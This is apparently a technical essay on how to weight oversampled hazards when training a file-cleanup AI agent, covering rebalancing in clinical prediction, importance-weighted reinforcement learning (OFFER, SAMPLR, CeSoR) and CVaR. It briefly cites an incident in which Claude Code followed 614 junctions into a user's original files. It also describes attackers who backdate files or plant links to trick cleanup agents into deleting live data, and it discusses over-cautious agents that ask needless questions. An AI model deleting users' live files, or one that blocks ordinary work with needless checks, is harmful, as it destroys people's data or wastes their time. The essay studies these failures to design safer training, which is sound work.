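The same paper has a case study using data from 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary. The tumour was malignant in 20% of them. Balancing the data multiplies the predicted odds of cancer by about 4.2, so a woman with a 10% risk would get a prediction of about 32%. If doctors refer patients for specialist surgery at 30%, she would be referred unnecessarily. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues calculated the net benefit, which counts correct referrals and subtracts unnecessary ones with a weight set by the threshold. At thresholds of 30% or more, the models trained on balanced data had a negative net benefit, so referring nobody would have been better.

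Balancing did help models find more cancers at the default threshold of 50%. The model trained on the original data found only 31% of them, while the models trained on balanced data found about 70% or more. But lowering the original model's threshold to 19%, the share of cancers in its training data, gave much the same result. This supports restoring deployment frequencies, since the lower threshold gives doctors the extra caution and the predicted risks remain accurate.

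Later work extends the result to more complex models. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) compared balanced and original training data on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, using models including gradient boosting, random forests and a neural network. Balancing slightly reduced discrimination or left it unchanged. It also raised the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, by 0.029 to 0.080 depending on the method. In *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction*, SMOTE raised the average gap between predicted and observed risk for logistic regression from 1.8 to 17.9 percentage points.

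The studies differ on whether developers can correct the resulting errors afterwards. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues almost eliminated the error in the intercept by refitting it alone on the original data. But according to a summary by Andersen and colleagues, Carriero and colleagues (2025), in *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models*, simulated a range of machine-learning methods and found that standard recalibration did not fully correct the errors. If a developer enriches the data first and converts the probabilities later, the conversion may therefore not work for a complex model.

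This evidence supports only part of the case for restoring deployment frequencies. The clinical researchers had fixed datasets, so they could only copy, discard or interpolate patient records. A developer who builds new hazards gives the agent new information, which may improve discrimination even though rebalancing did not in the clinical studies. Neither van den Goorbergh and colleagues nor Andersen and colleagues weighted the balanced examples back to their original frequencies during training. Their results show how uncorrected rebalancing distorts probabilities, but the evidence on weights comes from reinforcement learning.

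### Weighting rare events back

Frank and colleagues describe the environment as a mixture. At each step, a rare event happens with probability ε. If it does, a distribution g determines the next state s′. Otherwise, a distribution f determines it from the current state s and the agent's action a:

p(s′ | s, a) = (1 − ε) × f(s′ | s, a) + ε × g(s′ | s).

The simulator raises the probability of a rare event from its natural rate, ε, to ε̂ and leaves f and g unchanged. Each rare event gets a weight of ε/ε̂, and each normal step gets a weight of (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂). Computing these weights requires ε but not f or g. A rare event then contributes ε̂ × ε/ε̂ = ε on average, as it would at its natural rate, and the same cancellation works for normal steps.

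The method estimates the value of each state, meaning the total future reward the policy can expect from there, with later rewards discounted. After each step, it moves the estimate for the current state towards w × (reward + discounted value of the next state). It also adjusts ε̂ as it goes. It starts at one half and keeps two running totals: T, the contribution of rare events to the value, and U, the contribution of normal steps. It then sets

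ε̂ = |T| / (|T| + |U|),

within limits that stop either kind of step from disappearing. The rule samples rare events in proportion to how much they matter to the result, which reduces the noise in the estimate.

Compared with asking, a cleanup agent that always deletes loses 99 minutes on one directory in 1,000 and gains one minute on each of the others. For this policy, the rule sets hazards at 9.0% of episodes, the same share as in the altered prior from Breiman and colleagues' method with k = 99. A loss 99 times as large as the gain can therefore justify showing the agent about 100 times as many hazards just to make the estimates accurate. Weighting the episodes to restore deployment frequencies keeps the extra hazards from also making the agent more cautious.

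A weight of 1/k cancels the shift in the objective but keeps the benefit of enrichment. At k = 100, 100 hazards together carry the weight of one, but the estimate still averages over many different hazards, so it is much less noisy. The table shows the variance of the weighted return from one episode under the policy that always deletes. The average is the same in every row, a gain of 0.9 minutes per directory.

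| Enrichment factor k | Hazard share | Weight on hazards | Weight on benign episodes | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 9.99 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.101 | 1.009 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 0.011 | 1.099 | 0.40 |
| 999 | 50% | 0.002 | 1.998 | 1.21 |

At k = 100, the variance is 25 times smaller than without enrichment, so a batch of 512 episodes measures the policy as precisely as about 12,900 unenriched episodes would. Further enrichment can raise the variance again. In the half-and-half mix, each benign episode counts as two, and the variance is three times what it is at k = 100. These figures describe the accuracy of an average. In large networks that train for a long time, the episode weights can affect the final model less than these figures imply.

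The 2008 experiments show similar savings. In the smaller test, Frank and colleagues' method was more accurate than ordinary learning, even when ordinary learning ran for 2,300 times as many steps. It also did nearly as well as an earlier algorithm that can alter every transition probability in the simulator, although it controlled only ε̂. In the telecommunications network, the method raised the probability that some link would fail on a given day from 0.00896 to 0.155, an enrichment of about 20, and its estimates varied much less than estimates made at the natural failure rate.

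In the version for large state spaces, the correction multiplies the weights of successive steps, which can make the estimates very noisy. Frank and colleagues avoid this by assuming that rare and normal states share no features. That assumption fails when observations are ambiguous, as when live and scratch directories look the same to the agent. But if the hazard is set before the episode begins, a single weight for the whole episode is enough.

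### Learning a policy with OFFER

Estimating the value of a fixed policy is easier than finding a better one, partly because the best sampling rate changes as the policy does. Once the agent has learned to ask about every live directory, for instance, hazards no longer produce large losses, so there is less reason to sample so many of them. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) extends the approach to a policy that is still learning. It alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy, using importance weights to keep the expected change the same as it would be at the real frequencies. The second adjusts the simulator's settings to make the first update less noisy.

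With OFFER, the developer doesn't have to know in advance which events matter, because the method can identify which settings produce informative episodes. Frank and colleagues' method needs a list of the rare events and direct control over their frequency. Ciosek and Whiteson also proved that, under certain conditions, the policy converges to a local optimum for the real environment whatever sampling distribution the method uses, provided that no outcome has zero probability, so a poor choice of distribution only slows learning. Restoring deployment frequencies depends on this guarantee, which lets a developer choose the training mix for speed without changing which policy is best.

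OFFER was tested on a modified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted, so the car had to change direction at different points, and all penalties were 1,000 times larger. Ordinary learning at the natural rate improved on normal episodes but made almost no progress on the average penalty, because normal episodes hardly affected it. OFFER raised the share of rare episodes to about 80% and did far better overall, although it learned the normal episodes more slowly.

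In another version, the agent could not tell which kind of episode it was in, so it needed one policy for both, as with an ambiguous directory. OFFER sampled the rare episodes about 90% of the time, an enrichment factor of about 890 in odds. It again did much better than ordinary learning, and it soon caught up on the normal episodes too, because what it learned in one landscape was useful in the other. Rare episodes at 1% with 1,000 times the penalty make up about 91% of the expected penalty if the two kinds are otherwise alike. The right policy therefore depends mostly on the rare landscape, even after the weights have restored the real frequencies. Restoring those frequencies does not make an agent careless about rare disasters if the reward reflects their severity.

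The result was similar for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting a wall, which was usually far away but occasionally close. OFFER learned to avoid the wall in both cases, while ordinary learning never solved the task. In all these tests, Ciosek and Whiteson compared weighted enrichment with no enrichment. They did not train an agent on the enriched episodes without weights, so their results show that weights preserve the benefits of enrichment but do not show that leaving them out does harm.

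### Icy roads and fictitious transitions

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when adaptive curricula are used without a correction. These algorithms choose training situations according to how much the agent can learn from them. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is trained for roads that are occasionally icy, where the ice is hard to see. A curriculum would include a lot of ice because ice is difficult. The car might then learn to expect ice everywhere and drive slowly in fair weather.

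Jiang and colleagues show that, as with the directories, changing the frequencies can alter the best policy only if the agent can't be sure of the hidden condition from its observations. The simplest remedy, which they call naive grounding, is to let the curriculum choose everything except the hidden condition, which is drawn at its real frequency. The drawback is that the car gets little practice on ice.

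Their own method, SAMPLR, keeps the extra practice and corrects what the agent learns from it. It builds on Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), a curriculum that replays the situations where the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible result. At each step in a replayed situation:

1. The agent chooses an action from what it has observed so far.
2. The method works out how likely each hidden condition is, given those observations and the real frequencies, and draws one at random.
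3. A simulator applies the action under that condition.
4. The agent learns from the resulting reward and next state, which together make up a fictitious transition.

In the directory example, the curriculum might give the agent a live directory with no recent edit. SAMPLR would redraw the hidden contents, and 99.96% of the time the agent would learn from the result of acting on scratch data. Importance weights make the same correction by reducing the influence of each hazard episode. SAMPLR replaces the outcome instead, so the agent still trains at full weight in the situations the curriculum selects. But it needs a simulator that can reset to any state, and the real frequency of each hidden condition or a good estimate of it.

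In the first experiment, the agent goes through up to eight rooms and, in the last one, eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and the agent can't tell which. A correct apple earns 3 and a correct banana earns 10. The apple is correct with probability q = 0.7, so always choosing it earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, while always choosing the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. The banana is the better choice even though it is usually wrong. If a curriculum raised q above 10/13, or about 77%, the apple would become the better choice.

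The curriculum without correction did worst because it kept changing which fruit was more often correct, so the agent had no stable choice to learn. Random sampling at the real frequencies kept q at 0.7, but the agent struggled with the rooms and its average return levelled off at about 1.0. Naive grounding, which combined a curriculum over the rooms with the real frequencies for the fruit, did best. SAMPLR is identical to naive grounding in this task because the hidden condition affects only the final reward.

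The second experiment puts the icy road into a racing game. Each section of track may have invisible black ice, where the car can't brake or accelerate. In training, the real frequency of ice varied from track to track and averaged about 6%. Jiang and colleagues then tested the cars on longer Formula 1 tracks with different amounts of ice. The table gives average returns over ten training runs, with standard errors.

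| Ice on the test tracks | Random sampling | PLR, uncorrected | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real frequencies | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

The uncorrected curriculum had the lowest average return in every row. The car met less ice in training than it would have at the real frequencies, so over-caution does not explain the result. Jiang and colleagues suggest that PLR replayed ice-free tracks more often because they offer higher returns, so a car that drives them imperfectly falls further short of the best possible result. The experiment shows that wrong frequencies can reduce returns, but it does not test for the over-caution predicted in the icy-road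 example. Such a test would require a car trained on too much ice without a correction.

The comparison between SAMPLR and naive grounding is better evidence for restoring frequencies. Cars trained with SAMPLR met more ice per section of track, yet they scored 616 at the real frequencies, against 618 for cars trained with naive grounding. On tracks with 40% ice, they scored 195 against 75. The correction therefore kept the benefit of extra practice on ice without making the cars drive too slowly in ordinary conditions. The setup was favourable, though, because the researchers set the real frequency of ice themselves and used a second copy of the simulator as a perfect model of the road.

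## The case for keeping a deliberate bias toward hazards

Developers rarely know the real frequency of a hazard as exactly as Jiang and colleagues knew the frequency of ice. Someone who trains a cleanup agent has to estimate how often directories are live, and an attacker may later change that frequency. The reward may not reflect how bad a wrong deletion is. The developer may also doubt that the best average result is the right goal when some losses are permanent. Each of these problems is a reason to leave extra weight on hazards, though not necessarily as much as a particular training mix gives them.

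### A training mix in place of a missing penalty

Suppose a grader marks every cleanup as a pass or a fail. Deleting live files is a fail, and so is stopping to ask about scratch data. Both mistakes lose the same mark, so the reward ratio r is 1. An agent that trains on this reward at deployment frequencies should learn to delete anything with less than a 50% chance of being live.

Enrichment can make up for the missing penalty. If C is 99 and the developer sets k to 99 without weights, then k × w × r is 99 and the agent stops at the right threshold of 1%. With one live directory in 1,000, this takes 99 hazards for every 999 benign episodes, or 9.0% of episodes, the same share as in Breiman and colleagues' altered prior. A weight of 1/99 would restore the real frequencies, but it would also cancel the only thing in training that made a lost directory count for more than a needless question.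 The product would return to 1 and the threshold to 50%, so the agent would delete a directory that has a 40% chance of holding someone's only copy.

The ranking method of Agarwal and colleagues comes close to this situation because its rewards barely reflect how much damage an attempt did. A developer using such a ranking can't simply set a penalty of 99.

They can still state the severity without tying it to the number of hazards. If the grader can return a number, they can set r to 99 and w to 1/k. If it can only pass or fail an attempt, they can set w to C/k. In a half-and-half mix, k is 999, so w is 99/999, or about 0.1, and the product is again 99.

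Setting k to C also requires knowing the deployment odds, just as restoring does. Because k compares the mix with those odds, a developer who doesn't know that one directory in 1,000 is live can't tell which mix has a k of 99. If they choose a half-and-half mix and leave it uncorrected, the effective cost ratio is 999, and the agent stops when the chance that a directory is live reaches 0.1%. The missing penalty therefore justifies only one particular weight on hazards, and a developer who doesn't calculate the mix that gives this weight would choose it only by luck.

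### Permanent losses and the worst 5% of outcomes

A developer might also want extra weight on hazards because an agent that does well on average can still cause a disaster. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a patient about to have a knee replaced. The patient will have the operation only once or twice, so they may care more about how a single operation could turn out than about the average over hundreds. A user who loses their home directory is in a similar position, because they don't benefit from the minutes the agent saved other users.

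A common way to put this concern into an objective is to use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. When α is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst possible outcome.

Take again the agent that deletes every directory without asking, and treat each directory as one episode. Its average gain is 0.9 minutes. The worst 5% of its outcomes consist of the 0.1% of directories that were live, where it loses 99 minutes compared with asking, and another 4.9% that were not, where it gains one. Its CVaR at 5% is therefore

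(0.1 × −99 + 4.9 × 1)/5 = −1.0.

An agent that always asks scores 0 every time, so its CVaR is 0. A developer should prefer the agent that deletes everything if they go by the average, but the one that always asks if they go by CVaR at 5%.

CVaR is also an average under altered probabilities, which is why it looks so much like enrichment. If P(x) is the probability of outcome x and R(x) is its return, then

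CVaR = the minimum over ξ of Σ ξ(x) × P(x) × R(x),

where each multiplier ξ(x) lies between 0 and 1/α, and the altered probabilities ξ(x) × P(x) add up to one. The minimum puts as much probability as it can on the worst outcomes, but it can't raise any of them by more than 1/α. At α = 5%, that allows a factor of 20. For the agent that deletes everything, the live directories go from 0.1% to 2% and the rest make up 98%. The average is then 0.02 × −99 + 0.98 × 1, which is −1.0 again. In odds, this is an enrichment factor of about 20.4.

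In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved that conditional value at risk (CVaR) also describes caution about errors in a model. They imagine an adversary who can multiply the probability of each event as an episode unfolds. The product of the multipliers along any course of events may not exceed a budget η. With a budget of 20, the adversary could double the chance of one bad event and make the next one ten times as likely, which would use up the budget for that run. The highest average loss that such an adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the loss at level 1/η.

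A developer who trusts the simulator but cares about the worst 5% of runs wants the same policy as one who cares about the average across runs but thinks the simulator may understate the chance of some runs by a factor of up to 20. Because that limit applies to the whole run, this caution is milder than assuming the worst at every step, which Chow and colleagues describe as very conservative.

CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, can't make up for a missing penalty. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) studies classifiers that lose one point for any mistake and none for a correct answer. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, its CVaR is its error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1, so the classifier with the fewest errors also has the best CVaR. With pass-or-fail marks, an agent that deletes everything fails on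 0.1% of directories, which gives it a CVaR of 0.02 at α = 5%. An agent that always asks fails on 99.9% and has the maximum CVaR of 1. Minimising CVaR therefore favours deleting everything, because a lost directory and a needless question each lose one point.

*Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) adds that if every available model has an error rate above α, they all have a CVaR of 1, so CVaR can't rank them.

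Zhai and colleagues got around their own result by choosing at random among several classifiers. Suppose five classifiers are each right 90% of the time and no example fools more than one of them. Each has a CVaR loss of 1 at α = 10%, but a random choice among the five has a loss of 0.2. This works because they average over the random choice before looking for the worst examples. A user who loses files on an unlucky draw still loses all of them, so the method suits fairness across many examples better than protection against a single disaster.

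### Why a fixed mix does not reproduce CVaR

The altered probabilities in CVaR follow the policy's own worst outcomes, so they change as the policy changes. The factor of 20 therefore doesn't by itself justify training without weights on a mix fixed at 2% hazards.

The directories show the difference. A recent edit appears in 60% of live directories and 5% of scratch directories. The table compares the returns of three policies, in minutes relative to asking.

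| Policy | Average at real frequencies | Average with 2% hazards | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every directory | 0.90 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Ask only if there is a recent edit | 0.91 | 0.14 | −0.79 |
| Ask about every directory | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that trains on the fixed mix should learn to ask only about recent edits, while an agent that maximises CVaR should ask about everything. The last two columns match for the policy that deletes everything, which is where the 2% figure came from, and for the policy that always asks, where every outcome is 0. They differ in the middle row because the worst 5% of outcomes there are the few live directories the agent deleted and many scratch directories it asked about. The minutes it saved by deleting scratch data fall outside the worst 5%, so they don't offset the losses.

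Always asking would be the best policy under a fixed mix with slightly more hazards, about 2.4%, but that is more than the factor of 20 allows. If hazards stay at 2%, the mix would also need about four times the usual share of scratch directories with recent edits. A developer would have to know the CVaR-optimal policy to work out either mix.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for a related goal, doing well on the worst of several known groups. For convex problems, where the loss has a single valley, some fixed set of weights gives the best worst-group result, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex problems, which include training neural networks, such weights may not exist. In a counterexample with two data points, the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every fixed weighting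 leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

The same paper compares ordinary training, training with fixed weights that make all groups count equally, and training that keeps shifting weight to the group with the highest loss. Waterbirds and CelebA are image datasets, and MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs. The figures are percent accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Fixed weights | Shifting weights |
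|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Fixed weights gave most of the benefit on the images, which is good evidence that a crude bias toward rare groups can help. But they did slightly worse than no weights on the sentences, apparently because the model concentrated on the rare group at the expense of the others. Theory is of little help in predicting which will happen, since most guarantees for this kind of training still cover only convex problems, according to *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026).

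CVaR's dependence on the policy has also misled specialists. Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm for finding the policy with the best CVaR, and many researchers adopted it. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the algorithm can fail however finely it divides the risk levels. It in effect fixes the adversary's altered probabilities first and then picks the best action in each state. In reality, the policy comes first and the adversary responds to it, so the algorithm can compute a better worst case than any policy achieves. The method still correctly measures the CVaR of a fixed policy, and the equivalence with model errors still holds.

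The algorithm was also supposed to produce one policy that works for every starting level of α. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an example in which such a policy would have to take three different actions in the same situation.

Methods that do aim at CVaR during training adjust the sampling as the learner changes. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) treats training as a game in which a sampler looks for examples with high losses while the learner tries to reduce those losses. If both play well enough, the learner's CVaR approaches the best achievable value.

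A developer who worries about permanent losses may not need CVaR, because they can raise C and still aim for the best average. If losing a home directory is as bad as asking 10,000 questions, C should be 10,000 rather than 99, and the agent will stop at a probability of about 0.01%. CVaR is for someone who, even after correctly setting how bad each loss is, would give up some of the average to improve the worst cases. They also have to choose α, which can change which policy is best. At α = 50%, asking only about recent edits is again the best of the three policies.

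### Hazard rates that nobody has measured

Restoring deployment frequencies requires an estimate of them, and for a new product that estimate may be little better than a guess. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that one directory in 10,000 is live and a 10% chance that one in 100 is. The mean rate is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109,

which is about 11 times the likelier value. If a wrong deletion costs 999 times as much as a question, the stopping threshold is 0.1%. At the likelier rate, the agent should delete a directory it knows nothing about. At the mean rate, it should ask. A developer who restores the likelier frequency will therefore make the agent too bold, and enrichment by a factor of 11 over that frequency would correct the mistake.

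The calculation doesn't support any enrichment beyond the mean hazard rate. For a fixed policy, the average return is linear in the hazard rate, so the average over the developer's two guesses equals the return at the mean rate. Using that mean, 0.00109, as the deployment frequency already accounts for the uncertainty, so adding a further margin for it would count it twice.

Someone could still object to treating a guess about a rate like a known rate. Many people prefer a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds, even when their best estimate of the odds is the same. This preference, called ambiguity aversion, does justify planning for a rate above the mean. The developer can calculate how far above by applying the CVaR formula to the two guesses. At α = 20%, the chance of the higher rate can rise from 10% to 50%, which gives a rate of 0.00505, or 4.6 times the mean. At α = 10%, the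 developer plans as if the higher rate were certain. A developer who wants this margin can choose α and derive the weight from it, but can't do this with a mix whose k is unknown.

The margin should shrink as evidence comes in. About 92% of the mean comes from the 10% chance that hazards are common. If the developer checks 500 deployed cleanups and finds no live directory, that chance falls to less than 0.1%, and the mean rate falls to 0.000108, close to the lower guess. With weights, the developer can use the new rate in the next training run. Without a record of how much of the original mix was a guess about frequency, the developer won't know how much of it to remove.

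### Hazards that someone creates on purpose

An attacker can raise the frequency of hazards after the developer has measured it. Suppose someone learns that an agent deletes directories with no recent edits. They could backdate the files in live directories, or replace scratch data with links to live files, like the 614 junctions that Claude Code followed into a user's original files. More of the directories that the agent deletes without asking would then be live, but weights based on the old frequencies would train it to keep deleting them.

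Chow and colleagues' adversarial model makes this argument precise, although they were concerned with modelling errors. If an attacker can make any course of events up to 20 times as likely, the policy with the best guaranteed average is the one with the best CVaR at 5%. An agent that prepares only for past frequencies has no such guarantee.

How much extra caution this justifies depends on what the attacker can do. Backdating every live directory would raise the chance that an unedited directory is live from 0.04% to about 0.1%. If deleting a live directory is 99 times as bad as asking unnecessarily, the agent should ask only when that chance is above 1%, so it should still delete the directory. To make asking the better choice, the attacker would also have to make live directories nearly ten times as common. That may be easy for an attacker who can write to the user's disk but impossible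 for one who can only send email.

A fixed bias is also a poor defense against attackers, who don't make all hazards more common equally. They look for what the current agent handles badly, and once it has learned to check for links, they will try something else. The developer chooses the mix before training, so it can't be based on the weaknesses that remain afterward. The bias will make the agent ask more often about ordinary directories, including many that no attacker would bother with. Someone who wants to waste a user's time can exploit this caution by making scratch data look as if it is in use.

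### CeSoR and the guarded maze

The adversary in Chow and colleagues' theorem and the human attacker both respond to the policy, so the mix of training conditions should change as the agent does. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that does this, the cross-entropy soft-risk algorithm, or CeSoR. It oversamples conditions in which the current policy does badly, then uses importance weights to restore the real frequencies. The caution comes from the objective, which is CVaR at a stated α instead of the average return.

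In the main example, an agent has to cross a small maze to a target worth 16 points. It loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path goes through a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes, and the guard takes a number of points that varies widely and averages 32. The agent sees only its own location, so it can't tell whether a guard is present. On average, the agent loses 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points to the guard on the short path, which is less than it would lose from the extra steps on the long path. But in the worst 5% of episodes on the short path, the guard takes about 76 points on average, so the long path is better for CVaR at 5%.

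The standard way to train for CVaR is to run a batch of episodes and learn only from the worst ones. With 400 episodes and α = 5%, that leaves 20. Greenberg and colleagues found that this method, GCVaR, soon learned to avoid the guard but never learned to take the long path. At one point, up to half the episodes in a batch reached the target by the long path, but none were among the worst 20, so the algorithm never learned from them. Most of the worst episodes reached neither the guard nor the target and had the same return of −32, which gave the algorithm nothing to learn from, and training stalled. Greenberg and colleagues call this problem blindness to success.

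They also proved that a method with these settings is very unlikely to escape. If the worst 25% of returns are identical, its chance of seeing anything better in a million updates is below one in ten million.

CeSoR changes both the sampling and the learning. For each batch:

1. It draws 20% of the conditions from their real distribution and the rest from a sampler. In the maze, the conditions are whether there is a guard and how much the guard charges.
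2. It gives each condition from the sampler an importance weight, limited to between 1/5 and 5. Conditions from the real distribution have a weight of 1.
3. The agent runs one episode under each condition.
4. The algorithm adjusts the sampler towards the conditions that led to the lowest returns.
5. It updates the policy using the weighted episodes with the lowest returns. At the start of training, it uses nearly all of them. The share then falls steadily and reaches α after 80% of training.

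The gradual change in the last step lets the agent learn from successful episodes early on. On its own, it would also make the agent less cautious, because the agent would spend most of training learning from something close to the average. The sampler counteracts this by showing the agent many expensive guards.

Sampling from the worst outcomes also makes learning more efficient. Greenberg and colleagues proved that if the sampler could draw episodes exactly from the worst fraction α, the variance of each update would be at most α times its value under ordinary sampling. Each of these episodes would appear 1/α times as often and have a weight of α. Variance depends on the square of the weight, so the higher frequency cancels only one of the two factors of α. At α = 5%, the variance would fall by a factor of at least 20. Real samplers only approximate the worst outcomes, so the gain is smaller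 in practice.

CeSoR's limits on the weights leave some bias in place. In the directory example's mix with k = 100, a hazard should have a weight of 0.011, but CeSoR's lower limit would raise it to 0.2. Hazards would still count about 18 times as much as they do in deployment. Greenberg and colleagues use the limits to keep training stable, but a developer who oversamples hazards heavily would need to loosen them or accept more caution than the chosen α implies.

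### Results in the maze, on the road and on servers

In the maze, CeSoR's average return was two points lower than that of ordinary training, but its return in the worst 5% of episodes was 56 points higher.

| Method | What the agent learned | Average return | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Take the short path | 4 | −63 |
| GCVaR | Avoid the guard without reaching the target | −32 | −32 |
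| CeSoR | Take the long path | 2 | −7 |

Both of CeSoR's changes were necessary. The agent suffered the same blindness as GCVaR when trained with the sampler alone, and it learned the short path when trained with the gradual schedule alone. Once the agent trained with both had learned to avoid the guard, the guard's price no longer affected the returns, and the sampler drifted back to the real distribution. A fixed mix with many expensive guards would have kept showing them to an agent that had nothing more to learn from them.

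The second test was a driving game in which the agent follows an erratic car for 30 seconds. The leading car chooses a new action every 1.5 seconds, with a 0.2% chance of braking hard each time, so it brakes hard in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR reduced the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes (α = 1%) by 28% compared with the other methods. Its agent kept a safer distance and avoided the rare collisions that occurred after ordinary training. The GCVaR agent stayed so far back that it did worse than the ordinarily trained agent even on CVaR, the measure GCVaR is meant to improve.

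In the third test, the agent decides how many servers to run while requests arrive. A sudden peak in demand comes about once in 72 one-hour episodes. Ordinary training produced an agent that normally ran four servers and added more when needed. GCVaR's agent ran eight all the time, much like a cleanup agent that asks about everything. CeSoR's agent normally ran five and added more during peaks. Its cost in the worst 1% of episodes was 44% lower than with ordinary training and 17% lower than with GCVaR. On average, it cost 7% more than ordinary training and 33% less than GCVaR.

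These results come from small policies, the largest with a single middle layer of 32 neurons, in simulators where the researchers could control the dangerous conditions. No agent in the comparison trained on the oversampled conditions without weights to correct for the oversampling, so the experiments don't measure how much an uncorrected bias would have hurt performance. CeSoR also depends on a reward that distinguishes bad outcomes from terrible ones. If the reward were only pass or fail, an agent that failed more than 5% of the time would get the same reward for every episode in its worst 5%, which is what stopped GCVaR from learning in the maze.

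## When enrichment and a severe penalty charge for the same harm twice

The argument for restoring deployment frequencies depends on the reward already reflecting how bad each harm is. The argument for keeping extra hazards was clearest with a pass-or-fail grader, whose scores don't reflect severity. Many rewards reflect severity only partly, so a developer has to work out how much they reflect before deciding how far to correct the training mix. Suppose an agent wipes someone's files. One team might respond by adding hundreds of similar directories to the training set, while another raises the penalty for deleting live files. Either change may be sensible alone, but making both multiplies their effects.

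### How much of the enrichment to cancel

An agent in effect trains on a cost ratio of k × w × r, so it stops when the deployment probability of a hazard is above 1/(1 + k × w × r). The right threshold is 1/(1 + C). The two are equal when

w = C/(k × r).

Fully restoring deployment frequencies (w = 1/k) is therefore right when r = C, and leaving the mix uncorrected (w = 1) is right when k × r = C.

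Suppose a wrong deletion is 100 times as bad as a needless question, so C is 100. The developer can make the agent careful with a penalty of r = 100, with enrichment of k = 100, or with both. The table shows the results of 1,000 decisions about directories that each have a 0.2% chance of being live, and another 1,000 where the chance is 2%. One unit of harm is one needless question.

| Training | k | w | r | k × w × r | Threshold | Cost at 0.2% | Cost at 2% |
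|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 200 (deletes) | 2,000 (deletes) |
| Penalty only | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.99% | 200 (deletes) | 980 (asks) |
| Enrichment only | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.99% | 200 (deletes) | 980 (asks) |
| Both | 100 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 998 (asks) | 980 (asks) |
| Both, with w = 1/k | 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 0.99% | 200 (deletes) | 980 (asks) |

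At 0.2%, two of the 1,000 directories are live. Deleting all 1,000 causes a loss of 2 × 100 = 200, while asking about each one causes a loss of 998, one for each needless question. The agent trained with both enrichment and the severe penalty asks anyway, so its loss is about five times as large. At 2%, 20 directories are live, so deleting causes a loss of 2,000 and asking a loss of 980. Asking is the better choice, but the agent trained with neither one deletes them all.

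These two mistakes can do very different amounts of harm over an ordinary workload. Take 1,000 directories of which one is live on average, with recent edits in 60% of live directories and 5% of scratch directories as before. An agent with the right threshold asks only about directories with recent edits. It asks about 50 needless questions and deletes 0.4 live directories on average, for a total harm equal to about 90 needless questions. The agent with neither device deletes everything, which is as bad as 100 needless questions. The agent with both asks about everything, which means 999 needless questions. Double-counting is therefore far worse here than ignoring severity altogether. The order depends on C, though. If losing a directory were as bad as 10,000 needless questions, deleting everything would be as bad as 10,000 needless questions, and asking every time would be the best policy.

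Often the penalty is severe but not severe enough. Suppose k is 100 and C is 100, but r is only 10. The right weight is 100/(100 × 10), or 0.1, so both extremes are wrong. Fully restoring the original frequencies would set w to 0.01 and give a threshold of 9.1%, so the agent would delete directories with a 2% chance of being live. Making no correction would give a threshold of 0.1%, so the agent would ask about directories with a 0.2% chance.

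The right weight can also be greater than 1. With k = 10, r = 1 and C = 100, each hazard episode should get a weight of 10, because the enrichment and the penalty together still understate the harm.

### Margineantu's rule for changed frequencies and costs

Classifier researchers ran into the same problem with stratification, a name for rebalancing training data in proportion to costs. Margineantu (2000), in *When Does Imbalanced Data Require Cost-Sensitive Learning?*, pointed out that this distorts the original distribution, and that standard decision rules assume the training frequencies match those in later use. He derived a rule for when they don't. The expected cost of choosing a class is a sum over all the other classes, in which each contributes

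(frequency in use / frequency in training) × probability under the training mix × cost of missing that class.

The classifier should choose the class with the lowest sum. For two classes, this means the agent should ask when

training odds of a live directory × C/k > 1.

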